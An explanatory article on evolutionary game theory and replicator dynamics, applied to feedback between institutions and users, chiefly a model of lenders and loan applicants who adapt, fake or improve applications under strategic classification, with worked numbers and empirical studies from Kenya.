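# Evolutionary game theory as a model of feedback between users and institutions

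## How strategies spread and how institutions enter the equations

Evolutionary game theory uses mathematics to model large populations whose members interact repeatedly and tend to abandon behavior that serves them badly. Biologists created it to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious fighting. John Maynard Smith and George Price popularized it in a 1973 paper, and Taylor and Jonker gave it its standard differential equation in 1978. Economists later found that the same equation describes people who copy one another's choices rather than inherit them.

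That second reading suits institutions and the people who deal with them. For example, when a bank tightens its lending criteria, some applicants repair their finances while others learn to fake a better application, and the bank then revises its criteria again. The best choice for each side depends on what the other is currently doing.

A *strategy* is one of the options open to a member of a population, such as faking a loan application or improving it. Its *frequency* is the fraction of the population using it at a given time. Its *payoff*, which biologists call "fitness", is its average gain, net of costs, given what everyone else is doing.

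### From copying to the replicator equation

Suppose a population has n strategies with frequencies x₁ to xₙ and payoffs f₁ to fₙ. Now and then, each person meets another member at random and compares payoffs. The person switches to the other's strategy only if the other earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. An assumption about how individuals switch strategies is called an *update rule*. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, calls this one pairwise proportional imitation.

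Take any two strategies i and j. Meetings between their users happen at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ. If i pays better, people move from j to i at the rate xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ) and nobody moves the other way. If j pays better, people leave i, and the same expression, now negative, gives the loss. So the net flow into i from j is xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ) in either case. Adding up over all j, and remembering that the frequencies sum to one, gives

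dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ), where φ = x₁f₁ + … + xₙfₙ is the population's average payoff.

These are the *replicator dynamics*. A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. The factor xᵢ keeps an unused strategy at zero forever, however profitable it would be, since there is nobody to copy it from.

With only two strategies, one frequency x is enough, because the other is 1 − x. Then f₁ − φ equals (1 − x)(f₁ − f₂), and the equation becomes

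dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂).

The payoff gap determines which strategy spreads. The factor x(1 − x) measures how often users of different strategies meet, so change is fastest at an even split and very slow when nearly everyone uses the same strategy. With a constant payoff advantage of 1, a strategy takes about 4.6 units of time to grow from 1% to 50% of users, and another 4.6 to reach 99%.

A textbook chapter, *Replicator Dynamics*, works through an example about animals that either share food or grab it. Two sharers get 2 each. A sharer who meets a grabber gets 1 and the grabber gets 3. Two grabbers fight and get nothing. If x is the fraction of sharers, a sharer earns 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x on average and a grabber earns 3x. The gap is 1 − 2x, so

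dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

At x = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.048, so after a time step of 0.1 the fraction of sharers falls to about 0.595. After ten such steps it is 0.561. A population that starts at 0.4 climbs to 0.439 in the same time. Both approach one half, where the two strategies earn the same and copying no longer favours either. Everyone then earns 1.5, although in a population of only sharers each would earn 2. Copying success doesn't lead to a population of only sharers, because the first grabber there earns 3 and attracts imitators.

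### Rest points and basins of attraction

A *rest point* is a set of frequencies at which nothing changes. The food-sharing equation has three, at x = 0, ½ and 1. A rest point is *stable* if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, which depends on the slope of the right-hand side there. At ½ the slope is −0.5, so a small deviation shrinks like e^(−t/2). This matches the numbers above, where a deviation of 0.1 shrinks to 0.061 after one unit of time. At 0 and 1 the slope is +1, so small deviations grow.

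When several frequencies change at once, a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, replaces the slope. Its eigenvalues give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink along different directions. The rest point is stable if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts and unstable if any has a positive real part. If they are purely imaginary, paths rotate around the point, and the linear approximation can't show whether they spiral in or out.

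When users of two strategies meet in random pairs, there are three main outcomes. If one strategy has the higher payoff whatever others do, it takes over. If each has the higher payoff when it is rare, as with sharing and grabbing, a mixture is stable. If each has the higher payoff when it is common, both uniform populations are stable, and an unstable rest point between them separates their *basins of attraction*, the sets of starting frequencies that lead to each outcome.

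Sandholm's example is the stag hunt. A hare hunter always earns h, while a stag hunter earns a larger amount s, but only if the partner also hunts stag. With h = 1 and s = 3, stag hunting earns more on average once more than a third of the population does it, so its basin of attraction runs from one third to 1. If s is only 1.5, the border rises to two thirds. An institution can therefore change behavior permanently with a temporary subsidy, but only if the subsidy carries the population over the border.

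When there are many strategies, researchers estimate the size of a basin by simulating from random starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) reports a simulation by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which pairs of people each demand some slices of a ten-slice cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than ten. Equal division took over in about 62% of runs. This figure depends on treating every starting point as equally likely, a convenient simplification because a real population has one particular starting point.

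### Several populations, and two kinds of cycle

Loan applicants copy other applicants. They don't copy banks. So each population gets its own equation and its own average. Writing xᵢⱼ for the frequency of strategy j in population i,

dxᵢⱼ/dt = xᵢⱼ(fᵢⱼ − φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the average payoff in population i alone. The populations affect each other only through the payoffs.

Consider a toy game between users who comply with a rule or break it and inspectors who check or don't. It is the old game of matching pennies in different clothes. A user gains 1 by complying when checked or by breaking the rule when unchecked, and loses 1 otherwise. The inspector's gains are the reverse. With x the fraction of users who comply and y the fraction of inspectors who check,

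dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Compliance rises while more than half of the inspectors check, and checking falls once more than half of the users comply. When fewer than half of the inspectors check, compliance falls, and once it drops below half, checking rises again. At the rest point, where the fraction of users who comply (x) and the fraction of inspectors who check (y) are both one half, the eigenvalues are +i and −i, so the linear test can't determine whether the rest point is stable. In the full equations, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes along a path, so every path is a closed loop set by its starting point. Starting from x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, compliance swings between 40% and 60% forever. Starting from x = 0.9 and the same y, it swings between 10% and 90%.

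In a *neutral cycle*, a disturbance moves the system to another loop, and it stays there. A *limit cycle* is an isolated loop that nearby paths approach, so the system returns to it after a small disturbance. The difference matters for forecasting because the model's parameters determine the size of a limit cycle, whereas the size of a neutral cycle depends on where the system started and how it has been disturbed since.

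Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that when two populations meet in random pairs, the replicator dynamics are incompressible up to a change of speed. After that change, the flow preserves volume, so no region of starting points can contract onto a mixed rest point or an interior loop. Only outcomes in which each population uses a single strategy can be stable. If a model of users and institutions has a stable mixture or a limit cycle, something else must be responsible, such as payoffs that also depend on what others in one's own population do. In a single population, limit cycles are impossible with three strategies but can occur with four.

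Published work sometimes blurs this distinction. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) reports a "stable limit cycle" between AI developers and regulators. Once all users trust the product, however, the paper's equations reduce to exactly the two-population form above, so the loops must be neutral, and a simulation that started elsewhere could settle on a different one.

Institutions may also change more slowly than users. To model this, the inspectors' equation is multiplied by a constant ε, the *relative adaptation speed*, with ε = 1 for equal speeds. In the toy game, changing ε stretches the loops but leaves them closed. If inspectors adapt at a tenth of the users' speed and the fraction who check swings only between 40% and 60%, compliance swings between about 21% and 79%. In games with two stable outcomes, changing ε moves the border between their basins of attraction,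 so the same starting point can lead to a different outcome.

### Finite populations

The replicator equation treats the population as infinitely large. Models of finite populations work with individuals and probabilities instead, and most of them use the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics. A person with payoff f_A picks someone at random from the same population, with payoff f_B, and copies that person with probability

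p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

Here β is the *selection strength*. At β = 0 copying is random, with probability one half whatever the payoffs. If the other person earns 1 more, the probability is 0.52 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 1 and practically 1 at β = 10. People sometimes copy someone who earns less, and often do so when β is small. Only the product of β and the payoff gap enters the formula, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. A value of β from one study therefore means little in another that measures payoffs in different units.

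Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, worked out how this rule relates to the replicator equation. In a large population the frequency follows

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[β(f₁ − f₂)/2] + noise,

where the noise has size √(x(1 − x)/N) for a population of N. At an even split that is 0.05 for a hundred people and 0.005 for ten thousand. For weak selection the first term is just the replicator equation at a slower pace. The rest points and the direction of movement stay the same.

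In the long run, though, a finite population ends up uniform, even where the equation has a stable mixture, because copying alone can't bring back a lost strategy. In a game of the same type as the food-sharing one, with 20 individuals, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco found that cooperators took over in about 15% of cases at β = 0.05 and about 2% at β = 0.1. These odds were nearly the same for any starting share between a quarter and three quarters. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) note in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that the average time until a mixture disappears grows exponentially with population size and with selection strength. A stable mixture is therefore effectively permanent among millions of users, but may not be among a dozen regulators.

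Neutral cycles form closed loops only in the limit of an infinite population. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, simulated matching pennies with a local copying rule and found that in every finite population the path spirals outward from the middle until everyone on one side uses the same strategy.

To keep a finite population from getting stuck, modellers add *mutation*, a small probability that someone switches to a random strategy without copying anybody. If mutation is rare, the population is uniform nearly all the time. Occasionally a single person tries something else, and that novelty either dies out or takes over. When the novelty has a constant payoff advantage Δ, its chance of taking over is

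ρ = (1 − e^(−βΔ)) / (1 − e^(−NβΔ)).

For N = 100 and βΔ = 0.1, a new strategy has a 9.5% chance of taking over the population. One that makes no difference to payoffs has a 1% chance, and one with a disadvantage of the same size (βΔ = −0.1) takes over about once in 210,000 attempts. Researchers can use such probabilities to compute the share of time that the population spends in each uniform state, which is usually the main result in studies of this kind.

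*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) points out that the method becomes simpler with several populations. While one population is changing, the others are uniform, so the payoff gap between its two competing strategies stays constant and the short formula applies exactly. In the toy inspection game, the system then moves around four uniform states and, by symmetry, spends a quarter of its time in each. Average compliance is one half, as on the neutral loops, but compliers and rule-breakers almost never coexist.

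When the equation has two stable outcomes, the starting point determines which one the population reaches and stays in. In the finite version with mutation, the population eventually leaves either state, so the starting point doesn't affect the long-run share of time it spends in each. In the stag hunt with h = 1 and s = 3, a hundred people and β = 0.1, the population spends about 120 times as long hunting stag as hunting hare. That ratio is a very long-run average, and with strong selection it may take longer to emerge than any real institution lasts.

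Mutation that isn't rare still affects the dynamics in an infinite population, because the noise fades as the population grows but the flow of mutants does not. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* derives the resulting "replicator-mutator" equation from individual behaviour. In the food-sharing game, if a tenth of grabbers' offspring become sharers, the stable mixture moves from 50% sharers to 65%.

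### What the copying rule assumes

Under the copying rule, a person needs to know only their own payoff and that of one other person, and nobody looks ahead. Classical game theory assumes that players know the game, hold consistent preferences over every gamble among its outcomes, and reason about opponents who are reasoning about them. Experimental subjects often fail to meet these assumptions. For example, some prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

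Much of classical game theory carries over, including its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by being the only one to switch strategies. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, every stable rest point of the replicator dynamics is a Nash equilibrium, and every strict Nash equilibrium, where a player who switched alone would lose, is stable. The dynamics also show which equilibrium a population reaches from its current state, and when it reaches none.

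Evolutionary models make their own assumptions, some of them strong. People must be able to see and compare each other's payoffs, so an applicant who wants to copy successful fakers must learn who faked and what they gained. The set of strategies is fixed, so no one invents a new form of fraud. People react only to the current rule, not to one they expect next year. Everyone is also equally likely to meet everyone else, and relaxing this assumption can change the results considerably. In the cake-cutting game, a modest tendency to meet people with the same strategy (a correlation of 0.2, where 1 means meeting nobody else) raises the share of runs that end in equal division from 62% to nearly 100%.

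The update rule also affects whether a model cycles. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a result that if imitators in a cyclic two-by-two game observe two or more people before choosing, instead of one, the neutral loops vanish and the mixed rest point becomes stable. In rock-paper-scissors with losses larger than gains, the replicator dynamics spiral out to the edge, where nearly everyone uses the same strategy at any given time. If people instead switch to the best reply to the current mix, the same game settles into a limit cycle. Cycles in a model therefore depend on the update rule as much as on the incentives, and laboratory experiments are needed to test whether people copy success.

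### Three ways to represent an institution

The simplest way to put an institution into these equations is to treat it as one of many. Banks, audit firms or regulators then form a second population, whose members copy whichever of their peers does best. Alalawi and colleagues model regulators this way, on the grounds that governments may delegate enforcement to profit-seeking private auditors. The assumption looks reasonable for banks in a competitive market, but it's hard to see whom a country's only medicines agency would copy, or how often, unless agencies abroad count as peers.

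A sole authority can instead be modelled as a single decision-maker who adjusts a policy to pursue a goal. Users still follow the replicator equation. The institution either changes its policy y gradually in the direction that improves its objective W, as in dy/dt = ε ∂W/∂y, or jumps to the value it expects to work best once users have responded. *Mathematical Models of the Evolution of Institutions* (Gavrilets and Currie, 2023) reviews models of leaders who punish free riders. In some, leaders copy more successful leaders. In others, a leader predicts how the group will behave and maximises its own payoff accordingly. One study found that the two methods sometimes do equally well, but that prediction is more powerful.

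In the toy inspection game, the choice between these two representations changes the outcome. When inspectors copy one another, compliance cycles endlessly and averages one half. If a single inspectorate instead commits to checking slightly more than half of the time, complying is always the better strategy and compliance rises towards 100%. The inspectorate's own payoff is about zero whether or not it commits, so it would do this only if it valued compliance for its own sake. Cycles between users and regulators in a model may therefore result from assuming that regulators can't commit.

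In the remaining approach the institution is not a player at all. It appears as a changing condition r that alters the users' payoffs, such as a tax rate, a stock of fish under quota or the level of public trust:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[f₁(x, r) − f₂(x, r)] and dr/dt = ε h(x, r).

The function h describes how users' behaviour changes the condition. *Replicator Dynamics* cites a 2016 paper by Weitz and colleagues as a notable example of such a game, in which payoffs shift with the state of the population. Gavrilets and Currie describe a related scheme by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, in which a "political game" sets the rules of an "economic game". In one model of this type, group members vote on the fine for those who don't contribute to a shared good, and the fine then determines whether contributing is worthwhile. In the approach that uses h, r needs no payoff or peers, which suits laws and natural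 resources. The theorem that rules out limit cycles no longer applies, because r doesn't follow a replicator equation. The weakness of this approach is that the modeller specifies h by hand, whereas in the other two approaches the institution's behaviour follows from its incentives. The result is therefore only as good as the evidence for h.

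## Lenders and loan applicants who adapt to each other

Banks score loan applicants on things that applicants can change, such as declared income or the number of credit cards they hold. Once people learn what raises the score, some of them change those things, and the score becomes worse at predicting repayment. Computer scientists use the term *strategic classification* for the design of decision rules for people who respond to them.

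### One rule and one reply

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game in which each side moves once. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier f that labels every possible application as accepted (+1) or rejected (−1). The other, Contestant, knows the rule and may change application x into y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance raises f by 2, so a change is worth making only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants its label for the altered application to be correct for the original, so it chooses f anticipating Contestant's response. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with Jury as the leader and Contestant as the follower.

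Suppose a loan is worth 50 to an applicant, each extra point on a credit score costs 1, and only people who start with 600 points or more repay. If the bank accepts everyone with 600 points, applicants who start between 551 and 599 pay to raise their scores and get loans. If it raises the cutoff to 650, nobody who starts below 600 gains by paying to reach it, so the bank no longer lends to people who won't repay. But an applicant with 610 points, who would have repaid, now has to spend 40 to get the loan.

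In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the "social burden" as the average minimum that people who deserve acceptance must spend to get it. Assuming that reaching a state with better repayment prospects always costs more, they prove that an institution can improve on the accuracy of the best rule that ignores gaming only by raising the social burden. The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap widens as the institution gets more accurate.

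Most of this literature still models a single published rule and a single response to it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the Stackelberg game as the common formulation, in which the person being classified always gives the best response to the published classifier. Real applicants rarely know the rule exactly. They try different applications, hear what worked for others and apply again, while lenders revise their cutoffs.

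### Three populations

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models this longer process with replicator dynamics in three populations: lenders, good applicants and bad applicants. Lenders set either a Medium or a High cutoff. The paper drops the Low cutoff, which accepts everyone, because it never does better than Medium. Good applicants would repay the loan as they are, and they can either adapt, which means paying to look even better, or not adapt. Bad applicants would default as they are. They can pay the same amount to improve and become able to repay, or pay less to fake their application and remain unable to repay.

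In the first scenario, which the paper calls the "imperfect classifier", the two kinds of lender treat applicants as follows.

| | Good, doesn't adapt | Good, adapts | Bad, fakes | Bad, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium lender | Accepts, gets repaid | Accepts, gets repaid | Accepts, suffers default | Accepts, gets repaid |
| High lender | Rejects | Accepts, gets repaid | Rejects | Rejects |

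A lender gains g on a loan that the borrower repays, loses d on a default and gets nothing from a rejection. An applicant gets a benefit b from a loan, minus a cost of c for adapting or improving, or k for faking. Improving costs more than faking but less than a loan is worth (k < c < b).

Let p be the fraction of applicants who are Good, x the fraction of lenders who are Medium, y the fraction of Good applicants who don't adapt and z the fraction of Bad applicants who fake. A Medium lender then earns pg + (1 − p)[(1 − z)g − zd] per applicant, and a High lender earns p(1 − y)g. A Good applicant gets bx without adapting and b − c with it. A Bad applicant gets bx − k by faking and bx − c by improving. Subtracting one payoff from the other in each population gives three equations:

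dx/dt = ε x(1 − x)[pgy + (1 − p)(g − (g + d)z)]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[c − b(1 − x)]

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(c − k)

The factor ε is the lenders' relative adaptation speed. Lenders compete only through copying, because a lender's payoff doesn't depend on other lenders' cutoffs. In the model, applicants rejected by a strict lender don't apply to a moderate one instead.

Couto and colleagues mostly use g = 10, d = 50, b = 50, k = 1, c = 5, p = 0.5 and ε = 1. Suppose every population is split evenly, so that (x, y, z) = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Medium lenders lose 5 per applicant on average, because they lose more on defaults than they earn on repaid loans, while High lenders earn 2.5. The difference is −7.5, and multiplying it by x(1 − x) = 0.25 gives dx/dt = −1.875. A Good applicant who doesn't adapt gets 25 and one who adapts gets 45, so dy/dt = 0.25 × (−20) = −5. Faking yields 24 and improving yields 20, so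 dz/dt = 0.25 × 4 = +1.

Lenders therefore become stricter, Good applicants begin to adapt and Bad ones fake more, and each change reinforces the others. After a time step of 0.01 the system is at about (0.481, 0.45, 0.51). The gap between the two kinds of lender has widened to about −8, because strict lenders now lose fewer unadapted Good applicants and moderate lenders are fooled by more fakers.

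### Strict lenders and costly applications

From this starting point, and from all 8,000 that Couto and colleagues tried on an even grid, the system ends with every lender High, every Good applicant adapting and every Bad applicant faking. Lenders no longer make mistakes, because they accept all the Good applicants and reject all the Bad ones. But every Good applicant pays 5 to prove they are Good, which they already were. The paper measures *social cost* as the fraction of Good applicants who adapt, a simpler quantity than the social burden of Milli and colleagues, and here it reaches its maximum of 100%.

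Bad applicants all fake because of the model's assumptions. Medium lenders accept both fakers and improvers, and High lenders reject both, so an applicant gets the same decision either way, and faking reduces their payoff less. The assumption that High lenders reject improvers is odd, since improvers have become able to repay, and the recourse scenario below removes it.

Bad applicants also have no option to apply unchanged, which would save them the cost of faking when lenders are strict. According to the paper's appendix, adding this option would make no difference to lenders or Good applicants, which is nearly right. Without fakers, Medium and High lenders get the same payoff, so the single strict outcome becomes a short range of rest points with up to 2% (k/b) Medium lenders. Above that share, Bad applicants again do better by faking.

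A lenient outcome, with all lenders Medium, no Good applicant adapting and all Bad applicants faking, is a rest point too. It is stable if

p > d/(d + g).

Lending to every applicant without screening makes a profit exactly when this condition holds, since pg then exceeds (1 − p)d. With a loss five times the gain, more than five sixths of applicants (83%) must be Good. If the gain doubles to 20, the threshold falls to 71%.

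With 85% Good applicants, the strict and lenient outcomes are both stable. The lenient outcome's basin of attraction covers 15% of starting points at a gain of 10 and 30% at a gain of 20. It grows because Medium lenders make up for their defaults with loans to unadapted Good applicants, whom strict lenders reject, and they need fewer of these loans when each one earns more. At the unstable rest point between the two outcomes, 90% of lenders are Medium, all Bad applicants fake, and the fraction of Good applicants who don't adapt is d(1 − p)/(gp), which is 88% at the lower gain and 44% at the higher one.

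A market with mostly moderate lenders and few people polishing their applications would be more likely to end up lenient than the 15% suggests.

### Lenders who can spot a fake

In the second scenario, Medium lenders reject fakers, which changes one cell of the table. The lenders' payoff gap becomes g[py + (1 − p)(1 − z)], which is never negative, so a moderate cutoff is always at least as good as a strict one. The gap for Bad applicants becomes c − k − bx, so improving has the higher payoff when more than 8% of lenders are Medium.

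At the even starting split, the rates are +1.25 for Medium lenders, −5 for unadapted Good applicants and −5.25 for fakers. Good applicants still adapt quickly at first because half of the lenders are strict. They stop once more than 90% of lenders are Medium, and the system settles in a state where all lenders are Medium, no Good applicant adapts and all Bad applicants improve. The system reaches this state from 96% of the starting points on the grid.

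The paper's equations imply that lenders and applicants can get stuck. If all Good applicants adapt and all Bad ones fake, the two cutoffs accept exactly the same people, so lenders have no reason to switch. This state is stable as long as fewer than 8% of lenders are Medium. A regulator could end it by getting slightly more than 8% of lenders to use the Medium cutoff for a while, because Bad applicants would then begin to improve and Medium lending would become the more profitable choice.

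The good result assumes that every moderate lender detects every faked application, which Couto and colleagues consider hard to achieve in practice.

### Telling applicants how to qualify

*Algorithmic recourse* means telling a rejected applicant what they would have to change to be accepted. In the third scenario, Medium lenders again cannot spot fakes, but High lenders give recourse. Couto and colleagues represent this by changing one cell of the original table, so that High lenders accept Bad applicants who improve. The model leaves out second applications, delays and the cost of giving explanations. The lenders' gap is now pgy − (1 − p)dz, and the gap for Bad applicants is c − k − b(1 − x). Bad applicants do better by faking than by improving only if more than 92% of lenders are Medium.

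From the even split, all Good applicants end up adapting, all Bad ones improve, and lenders settle at about 65% High and 35% Medium. When everybody adapts or improves, both cutoffs accept everybody, so every mixture of lenders is a rest point. Mixtures with fewer than 90% Medium lenders are also stable, in the sense that applicants don't change their behavior. A different starting point leads to a different mixture, so an economist could learn little about lenders' incentives from the share of strict ones.

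With more moderate (Medium) lenders and fewer fakers at the start, for example at (0.85, 0.5, 0.1), the system cycles instead. Good applicants adapt at first and then stop. When nearly all lenders are Medium, Bad applicants fake. Once more than 20% of them do so, defaults make strict lending more profitable and the share of strict (High) lenders grows. When that share passes 8%, Bad applicants again do better by improving than by faking, so fakers become rare and Medium lenders recover. The cycles are centered on a rest point where 92% of lenders are Medium and 20% of Bad applicants fake. They occur when the share of Good applicants is below the same threshold, d/(d + g), as before. With a larger share, the lenient outcome with universal faking is stable.

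Couto and colleagues regard the cycles as more favorable than either the baseline or the mixtures in which everyone adapts, but this is less clear from the model's payoffs. The table lists the average payoff per applicant for the standard parameters. For the cycles, payoffs are averaged over time, and this average is the same for every loop.

| Scenario and long-run outcome | Lender | Good applicant | Bad applicant |
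|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifier: strict lenders, costly applications | 5 | 45 | −1 |
| Manipulation-proof classifier: moderate lenders, no faking | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| Recourse: mixture of lenders, everyone adapts or improves | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| Recourse: cycles | 4 | 46 | 45 |

Compared with the mixture, the cycles save Good applicants the cost of adapting, but strict lenders reject some of them, so Good applicants gain only 1 overall. Lenders lose 6, which leaves them slightly worse off than in the baseline without recourse. They would prefer to leave the cycle, but no lender can do so alone by changing its cutoff.

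### Loops of every size

The mixed rest point has two imaginary eigenvalues, about ±3.8i, so only the full equations can show what nearby paths do. Once no Good applicant adapts, the quantity

46 ln x + 4 ln(1 − x) + 5 ln z + 20 ln(1 − z)

stays constant along every path (for ε = 1). The cycles are therefore neutral. With 92% Medium lenders and 15% fakers at the start, faking swings between 15% and 26%. With 10% fakers at the start, it swings between 10% and 33%, while the share of Medium lenders moves between 85% and 96%. Small loops take about 1.6 units of time.

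If a shock leads a few Good applicants to adapt, they soon stop, because their average payoff over a loop is 1 higher when they don't adapt. The model predicts an average of 20% faking, but it doesn't predict the size of the swings because the loops are neutral.

Most credit markets also have few lenders, and in small populations neutral loops tend to widen until everyone on one side uses the same strategy. If all lenders became Medium, they would have no strict lender left to copy. Every Bad applicant would then fake, and lenders would lose 20 per applicant until one of them tried a strict cutoff again.

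The average level of faking at the center, pg/((1 − p)d), does not depend on the cost of faking or the cost of improving. If forgery became three times as expensive, the share of fakers would still average 20%, but the share of Medium lenders would rise from 92% to 96% because fewer strict lenders would be needed to keep faking in check. Doubling the lenders' gain would double average faking to 40%, since lenders would tolerate more defaults before tightening.

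### When lenders adapt faster

Banks can retrain a scoring model much more often than most people apply for a loan, but in the model this speed can hurt them. Couto and colleagues took the imperfect classifier with 85% Good applicants and a gain of 20, and raised the lenders' speed from ε = 1 to ε = 5. The basin of the lenient outcome grew from 30% to 52% of starting points. Lenders earn 9.5 per applicant in that outcome and 17 in the strict one, which is also stable.

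Changing ε doesn't move the rest points or affect their stability, but it can change which one the system reaches. When half of the lenders are strict, a Good applicant gains 20 by adapting, so unadapted Good applicants quickly disappear. While many of them remain, though, Medium lending is more profitable because strict lenders turn them away. If lenders switch fast enough, more than 90% are Medium before the unadapted applicants disappear. Good applicants then have no reason to adapt, so the lenient outcome, which includes fakers, persists. If lenders switch slowly, nearly all Good applicants adapt first, and a strict cutoff then keeps out the fakers while losing almost no good customers.

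When all Bad applicants already fake and half of the lenders are Medium, the equations have a constant of motion like the one for the cycles, which gives the exact border between the basins. If lenders and applicants change strategy at equal speeds, the lenient outcome requires a start with more than 96% of Good applicants not adapting. If lenders are five times faster, 75% is enough. At the other extreme, if lenders are extremely slow, applicants settle completely before any lender moves, and only starting points with more than 90% Medium lenders, which make up 10% of all starting points, lead to the lenient outcome.

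Each lender copies the cutoff that currently pays better, which is the moderate one. No lender takes into account that Good applicants would soon have adapted to a strict cutoff. When lenders copy faster, they respond more fully to a temporary advantage.

In the recourse scenario, higher speed also enlarges the lenient outcome's basin of attraction when that outcome is stable. When the outcome isn't stable, higher speed makes cycles more common but doesn't change their averages.

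Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, came to the opposite conclusion about speed. They studied a single decision-maker and a population that adapts gradually, and proved that whoever updates much faster becomes the follower in the Stackelberg game. For example, if an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a spammer's clicks depend almost entirely on the retrained filter. Spammers then do best by choosing messages that will still get clicks after the filter is retrained. In linear and logistic regression, both sides do at least as well when the decision-maker follows as when it leads, and sometimes better.

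Their linear example shows how this can happen. A bank predicts an outcome from one feature with a true weight of 1, and every applicant can raise the feature by up to 2 units. If they all raise it by m, the most accurate weight for the bank is 1/(1 + m²), and applicants gain m/(1 + m²). If the bank keeps one weight for a long time, applicants add the full 2 units whatever the weight is, so the bank does best to choose 0.2. Applicants then gain 0.4, and the bank's extra prediction loss is 0.4. If the bank instead retrains constantly, applicants learn that adding more lowers the weight, and they stop at 1 unit, where their gain is largest. Their gain rises to 0.5, and the bank's extra loss falls to 0.25. (The example needs a prediction rule without a constant term, because otherwise the bank could subtract an increase that everyone makes.) Zrnic and colleagues found the same pattern for logistic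 regression on simulated data, but the advantage of constant retraining vanished where applicants had little room for manipulation.

Couto and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may arise because they model a population of lenders, while Zrnic and colleagues model a single decision-maker. In both models, though, the slower side effectively moves first. The lending game has two stable outcomes, a strict one that is better for lenders and a lenient one that is better for Good applicants, and the side that moves first tends to get the one it prefers. In the regression game, the bank gains nothing by moving first, because its commitment leads applicants to push as far as they can. So whether frequent retraining helps a lender depends on the payoffs of the game it is in.

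Applicants in the model of Zrnic and colleagues also learn how the bank reacts and take that into account, whereas those in the lending model copy whoever is currently doing better, so they would never hold back to keep a lender's rule favorable.

### What has been measured

Couto and colleagues chose illustrative parameter values and estimated none of them from loan data, although Barsotti works at the Dutch bank ING. Two ratios matter most. The cost of adapting relative to the value of a loan (5 to 50) sets the point at which Good applicants stop adapting, which is 90% Medium lenders. The loss on a default relative to the gain on a repaid loan (50 to 10) determines whether the lenient outcome is stable. A bank could probably estimate the second ratio from its own accounts. Estimating the first ratio, or the rate at which applicants copy each other, would require data from applicants. Estimating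 ε would require data on how real lenders' cutoffs change over time.

No later study has tested the model against data, but two of its creators, Barsotti and Santos, have extended a related one. *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*, by Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, modeled a bank's explanations. Building on that model, *The impact of transparency and imitation over complex networks in strategic classification* (Barsotti and Santos, 2026) simulates applicants who imitate their neighbors in a social network. One bank sets a cutoff, and rejected applicants estimate it with some error. They then combine their own best response with what their neighbors do, and the bank catches some of the fakers.

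Vague information about the cutoff could hurt the lender, especially in dense networks. When people imitated the most extreme behavior around them, they changed their applications more in dense networks, and density increased faking more than honest improvement. The replicator equations can't produce these differences because they assume everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But the simulation has only one round of adaptation and a lender that doesn't respond, so it can't confirm or refute the cycles or the effect of speed.

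Field research shows both sides adapting. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), an ethnography of credit scoring in Kenya, reports that borrowers change SIM cards, which serve as their identity, or pay off one digital loan with another. Lenders have responded to defaults with more algorithmic scoring and new sources of data. This is the feedback loop that the model assumes, although an ethnography can't show which strategies are spreading or how fast.

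The closest thing to a test is an experiment, also in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). The researchers gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that imitated the digital-credit apps common there, which compute a credit score from how people use their phones. Regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid cash rewards instead. In some weeks it paid for a randomly chosen action, such as 3 shillings for every text message sent. The researchers estimated how hard each behavior was to manipulate from how much people changed it. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication easier than incoming. The tenth of people who were best at gaming found it at least 2.5 times as easy as the worst tenth, whereas in the lending model every Bad applicant finds faking equally hard.

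The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants faced a standard prediction rule and others a robust rule that took the measured costs into account. The standard rule for income penalized outgoing texts heavily, although people can easily send fewer of them, and the robust rule cut that penalty by almost three quarters. When participants could see the rule, the typical error across three such targets was $4.93 for the standard rule and $4.31 for the robust one. When they couldn't, the errors were $4.00 and $3.80. The average payment was about $3, so both rules predicted poorly. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income even before manipulation, so manipulation could not reduce accuracy much.

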